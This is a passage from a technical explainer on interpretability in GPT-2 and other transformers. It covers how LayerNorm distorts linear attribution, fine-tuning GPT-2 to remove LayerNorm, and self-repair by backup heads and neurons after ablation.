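A large perturbation therefore weakens everything else in the stream. Even a neuron whose input vector is at right angles to $v$ receives 29% less input when $t = 1$. The loss is greater where a layer multiplies two readings of the stream. An open gated neuron that reads only the old component produces about half its former output, because $0.707 \cdot 0.707 = 0.5$. If the experimenter adds such a vector at every position, the part of each attention score that comes from the old components also halves,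 which flattens the attention pattern.

Trained models use this effect. Baroni and colleagues studied "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have long output vectors that change all logits by about the same amount, which by itself leaves the probabilities unchanged. They affect the probabilities by changing the length of the residual stream, which changes the size of the gaps between logits after normalisation. Holding three of these neurons at their average activations raised the model's loss, but had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm. An attribution that treats the LayerNorm divisor as fixed would assign these neurons almost no influence on the gaps between logits.

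### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation causes much of the error in linear predictions, the predictions should be more accurate in a model without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made such a model from GPT-2 Small by replacing each LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, the divisor's average over 16 prompts. With a constant divisor, normalisation is a linear map plus a constant.

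Replacing all the divisors with constants at once damaged the model irreparably. Heimersheim instead replaced them one at a time and let the model adapt between replacements. He started with the normalisations before the MLP layers, then replaced those before the attention layers, first for queries and keys and then for values, and finished with the final normalisation. Because the residual stream vectors are much longer at the first token and end-of-text tokens, he used a separate constant for these tokens until near the end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one A100 chip.

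The best model without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that received the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for a passage, their accuracies were 29.5% and 30.0% respectively. Heimersheim concluded that treating normalisation as linear probably does not hide important behaviour. But the original model fails completely when LayerNorm's divisors are made constant, so its ability to adapt through fine-tuning does not show how it worked before.

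Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and added a training penalty that keeps the spread of the final stream's entries similar across positions. Kanavalau and colleagues removed all the chosen normalisations at the same time, using a shared gate that gradually shifts each one from its usual output to a fixed scaling. The table gives the loss on web text.

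| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss only slightly on ordinary text, but rare inputs can cause extreme errors. On a broader dataset, a few sequences on which Baroni and colleagues' XL model was highly overconfident raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. The models without LayerNorm are also more confident in general, and they mostly lose the unusually large residual stream norm at the first token. Results from them may therefore not carry over to the original models.

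Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact in GPT-2 Small. Fine-tuning without removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error, which was 58%, higher than in the original model.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not improve attribution patching's estimates on the residual stream, although Nanda had blamed normalisation for their inaccuracy. Baroni and colleagues tested the method before each block, using 480 prompts in which the model has to choose between two names. The total error per layer was 0.026 higher without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned control, a negligible difference given that it varied between layers with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

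### Replacing the derivatives

RelP keeps the original model and changes only the derivatives that attribution patching uses. One of its rules holds attention patterns constant, but Jafari and colleagues did not apply it in their experiments. For GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, they changed only the derivatives of normalisation and of the activation function. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, they also halved the derivatives of gated products.

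The table shows how well the two methods' estimates correlate with the effects of real activation patching. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary gradients and the second for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
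| Pythia-70M | 0.51 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

Averaged over the eight models, using RelP instead of ordinary gradients raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs, from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream, and from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs. Ordinary gradients already work well for attention outputs in most of the models, and in GPT-2 Small they do slightly better than RelP. Neither method does well in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

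In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select the sparse autoencoder features that matter most for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These features preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those chosen by integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

The geometry of patching helps to explain why a cruder derivative, which holds the normalisation divisor fixed, can predict better than the true one. Suppose patching replaces the stream (1, 0) with (0, 1), so the change is $v = (-1, 1)$. The true derivative ignores the first entry of $v$, because it points along the stream, and so predicts (1, 1), which includes the new content but keeps the old. With the divisor fixed, the prediction is (0, 1), which is correct.

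Freezing the divisor gives the exact normalised stream whenever the perturbed stream has the same norm as the original. Heimersheim notes that the divisor varies little between prompts, except at the first token and end-of-text tokens, so replacing a stream with one from another prompt often nearly meets this condition. Adding a large steering vector usually changes the norm too much. In the example where the perturbation has the same norm as the stream, freezing the divisor gives (1, 1), the same wrong answer as the derivative.

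### Which error is larger

For the direct effect on the logits, the final normalisation is the only source of error, and its size is easy to calculate. The total effect also depends on the neurons in later layers, and evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the MLP layers contribute more to its error than normalisation does. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching in GPT-2 Small, while changing the derivatives of both normalisation and the activation function improved it greatly. These results suggest that most of the improvement came from the change to the activation function's derivative. This is consistent with Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large disappear when the MLP outputs are held fixed.

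This comparison is indirect, though, because Baroni and colleagues measured absolute errors in a fine-tuned model, while Jafari and colleagues measured correlations in the original. The fine-tuned model may also have become more nonlinear elsewhere to make up for the missing normalisation. Testing Jafari and colleagues' rules one at a time would settle the question more directly, but they did not do this. Normalisation clearly matters in some settings, since Edin and colleagues' method usually performed worse without its frozen divisors than without its softmax correction.

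It is also unclear how much of the error comes from a patched neuron's own activation function and how much from later layers. If $M$ is the output score, its curvature with respect to the neuron's input $a$ is

$$\frac{d^2 M}{da^2} = g\,f''(a) + G\,f'(a)^2$$

where $g$ and $G$ are the slope and curvature of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the neuron's own curve and the second from the later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to later layers because the total curvature is almost uncorrelated with $f''(a)$. But that comparison leaves out $g$, which varies from neuron to neuron and can be positive or negative, so a low correlation is possible even if the first term dominates.

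The paper's other results are mixed. Its second-order correction removed 72% to 90% of the error for attention heads. These have no activation function of their own, so their error arises later in the model. For MLP neurons, the correction removed 56% to 67% of the error when the patch changed the neuron's input, but only 2% to 7% when it changed the output. The paper takes the 2% to 7% figure as a sign that the response is nearly linear after the activation function. If so, the neuron's own nonlinearity matters more than the paper's main argument implies.

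The balance between normalisation error and neuron error also depends on the perturbation $v$. When $v$ is at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, the next normalisation introduces an error of only about 0.5%, so any larger error must come from elsewhere. When $v$ is at right angles and as long as the stream, normalisation alone makes the prediction wrong by 29% of the stream's length along both the stream and $v$. An experimenter can calculate the normalisation error from the stream and $v$ without running the later layers. The error from neurons that switch on or off can't be calculated this way, because it depends on how close each neuron is to its threshold.

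## When later layers counteract a change

An ablation often lowers a logit by less than the ablated component contributed to it. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit through the direct path, but the logit falls by only 0.8 when an experimenter removes the head's output. The rest of the model has made up the other 1.2. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

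$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original normalisation divisor. In the example, this is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2. If the logit had fallen by 2.5, the result would be −0.5, which means that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

A prediction based only on the direct path is off by exactly the amount of self-repair. The Jacobian can give a better prediction, but only if the later components also respond to small changes in the head's output.

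### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered self-repair in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with one of them giving something to the other. After "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, the "backup name movers", compensated. Only four of these eight closely resemble name movers when the model is intact. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause of the self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

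McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

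McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed part of the repair in GPT-2 Small to head 10.7 (head 7 of block 10, counting from 0). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities across web text.

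If an ablation stops earlier heads from predicting a word, head 10.7 has less to suppress. In the name task, two copy-suppressing heads account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. Backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers that normally copy it are gone.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test in other models, including Llama-7B. Ablating many of the late heads led to self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the logit of the correct token rose after the ablation.

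Some of this repair happens without any later layer, because removing a head's output usually lowers the final normalisation's divisor. In the earlier example with "Rome" and "Paris", removing a head that contributed 1.6 to the gap therefore lowered it by only 0.36.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. They consider this figure rough, because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to avoid extreme values. In places they also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the opening example, normalisation would account for 0.6 of the 1.2 of self-repair under the first description and 0.36 under the second.

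A few neurons can also account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that contribute most to the repair usually lower the correct token's logit, and they lower it less after the ablation. These neurons differ between prompts, though. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

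### Is self-repair a failure of linearity?

Two different mechanisms could produce the numbers in the opening example. An erasing neuron might always write −0.6 times what the head writes. Or a backup head might write only when the first head contributes less than 1.2, making up the difference. The table shows how the logit changes when an experimenter moves the first head's contribution away from 2.0.

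| New contribution of the first head | Change in the logit with the erasing neuron | Change in the logit with the switching backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With the erasing neuron, the logit has a slope of 0.4, and the first-order approximation is exact in every row. With the switching backup, the slope at 2.0 is 1, so the Jacobian predicts a fall of 2.0 for full removal, the same as the direct path. We can distinguish the two mechanisms with half an ablation, but not with a full one.

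A backup head can write nothing in the original run and still respond linearly to the first head. Suppose it writes 1.2 minus 0.6 times the first head's contribution. It then writes 0 when that contribution is 2.0, and 1.2 when the first head is removed. Its slope is −0.6 throughout, even where its output is 0, so the Jacobian predicts its effect exactly. The approximation fails only if the backup's slope changes as the first head's contribution is removed, for example if it starts at zero.

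Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements on the intact model can miss dormant backup heads. They rank each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the name movers are gone. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score based on the intact model alone. Removing the name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

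This is strong evidence that the backups matter, but it does not show that their response is nonlinear. In the example with the silent linear backup, removing the first head reduces the output by 0.8, removing the backup changes nothing, and removing both reduces the output by 2.0. The joint reduction is 2.5 times the sum of the separate ones, although every response is linear. The scores from the intact model failed because they measure each head's own effect on the output, not how the head's output depends on the name movers.

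Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes mostly from responses that are already present in the intact model. They take two matched prompts, such as a true and a false version of a statement, and move a component's activation gradually between its values on the two. They call the position the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway, and −1 at the other prompt's value. The contribution of a later component $r$ then roughly follows a straight line,

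$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

and a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that $r$ counteracts the component. In four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later directions tested, mostly single neurons, had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

In the chat models, however, this measurement can make a nonlinear response look linear. It compares $r$ on the two prompts while the component's activations sit at equal distances on opposite sides of the midpoint. Suppose $r$ is a ReLU neuron that switches off exactly at the midpoint. Its outputs on the two prompts are 1 and 0 at a dose of 1, 0.5 and 0 at a dose of 0.5, and 0 and 1 at a dose of −1. The differences are 1, 0.5 and −1, which lie on a straight line when plotted against dose.

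The results for GPT-2 Small are more convincing, because those fits use a reference from the undisturbed run. Ahmad and colleagues changed two of the name movers and examined the ten known heads in later blocks. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these seven are backup heads. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Two of the ten heads barely responded. The remaining head, which suppresses copying as head 10.7 does, had a curved response that straightened when the experimenters controlled head 10.7 as well. These results suggest that even backup heads respond gradually, at least between the values that the name movers take on real prompts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may still activate only under ablation.

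McGrath and colleagues also describe self-repair as approximately linear, meaning that across prompts, the amount of repair is roughly proportional to the size of the direct effect. A mechanism that switched on and restored 70% of the missing effect would produce the same pattern, so this result does not show that the Jacobian captures the repair.

The proportional correction that Patrawala and colleagues measured between neighbouring blocks also occurs without any ablation. They used a block's Jacobian to find a subspace in which the block cancels the previous block's output one for one, and a smaller subspace in which the block reinforces that output. But they did not find the proportional correction in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

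The known mechanisms therefore differ in how well a first-order approximation can capture them:

| Mechanism | Does the Jacobian capture it? |
|---|---|
| Erasing neurons | Yes, while their activation functions stay nearly straight |
| Correction by the next block | Largely, since it grows roughly in proportion to the change |
| Copy suppression | For moderate changes, but it works through attention, which can saturate |
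| Backup heads that respond gradually | For moderate changes, for the same reason |
| Backup heads that switch on only after a large change | No |
| Final normalisation | For small changes only |

The direct path misses all of these, apart from normalisation if the calculation updates the final divisor.

A model might have such responses even if it has no need to survive ablations. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first one to do it may leave a signal that the task is done. In support, backup heads start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 Medium also writes less when experimenters add its own output to its input, in proportion to the amount added. But the idea does not cover every head. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that induction heads, which continue repeated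 sequences, do not show self-repair.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Self-repair could be partly an artefact of ablation, which can put the model into a state that no real text produces. The risk depends on whether the ablation replaces the component's output with zero, an average or, in resampled ablation, its output on another text.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

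Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor in the final layer normalization shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampled ablation. A smaller divisor amplifies everything left in the residual stream. For another head, which has no layers after it, zero ablation could even raise the correct logit when the head had been supporting it. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

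The dose scale shows a second problem. If $m$ is the midpoint between a component's values on two matched prompts and $\Delta$ is the other prompt's value minus the original one, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the statements. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −5 and moves the activation three times as far from 6 as swapping in the false statement's 4 would.

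Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the two values are 5.6 and 5.4 and the dataset's average is 5, the dose is again −5. In GPT-2 Small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8% for another. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements avoids such extremes, but about half of the replacements barely change the activation and the other half roughly swap it, so averaging over them mixes two different experiments.

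These problems can change the amount of self-repair, but they do not account for all of it. Repair appears under mean and resampled ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues see later components counteract changes that stay between two real activations. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference is probably because Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two neurons, while Rushing and Nanda replaced whole heads where those heads mattered most. Some of the repair under resampling may still be an artefact, because a resampled output can combine with the rest of the stream in a way that no text would produce.

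### How to read a small effect

A small change in the logits after an ablation shows that the model can do without the component on that prompt, but the component may still do a lot in the undisturbed model. An experimenter should therefore compare the total effect with the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 2.0 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, the total effect of 0.8 predicts the ablated model's logit, while the direct effect of 2.0 describes what the head writes.

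To find the source of the difference, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding some later components at their original outputs. If the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 0.8 when the last MLP layer is held fixed, that layer had offset about 1.0 of the drop. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads fixed, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably adjusted in turn.

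If the direct and total effects are both small, the component may still matter, either through indirect effects that cancel or because another component does the same job. Ablating it together with likely backups tests the second possibility. Rushing and Nanda consider partial repair a limited problem for identifying which components belong to a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out. However, components near the threshold, or with almost complete repair, can be misclassified.

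Before using a Jacobian to predict the effect of a change, the experimenter should also apply the change at half strength and at a small fraction of its strength. If the effect shrinks roughly in proportion, the later components are responding almost linearly over that range. If removing half of a head's output has as much effect as removing all of it, as with the switching backup, a derivative from the original run will overstate the effect of full removal.
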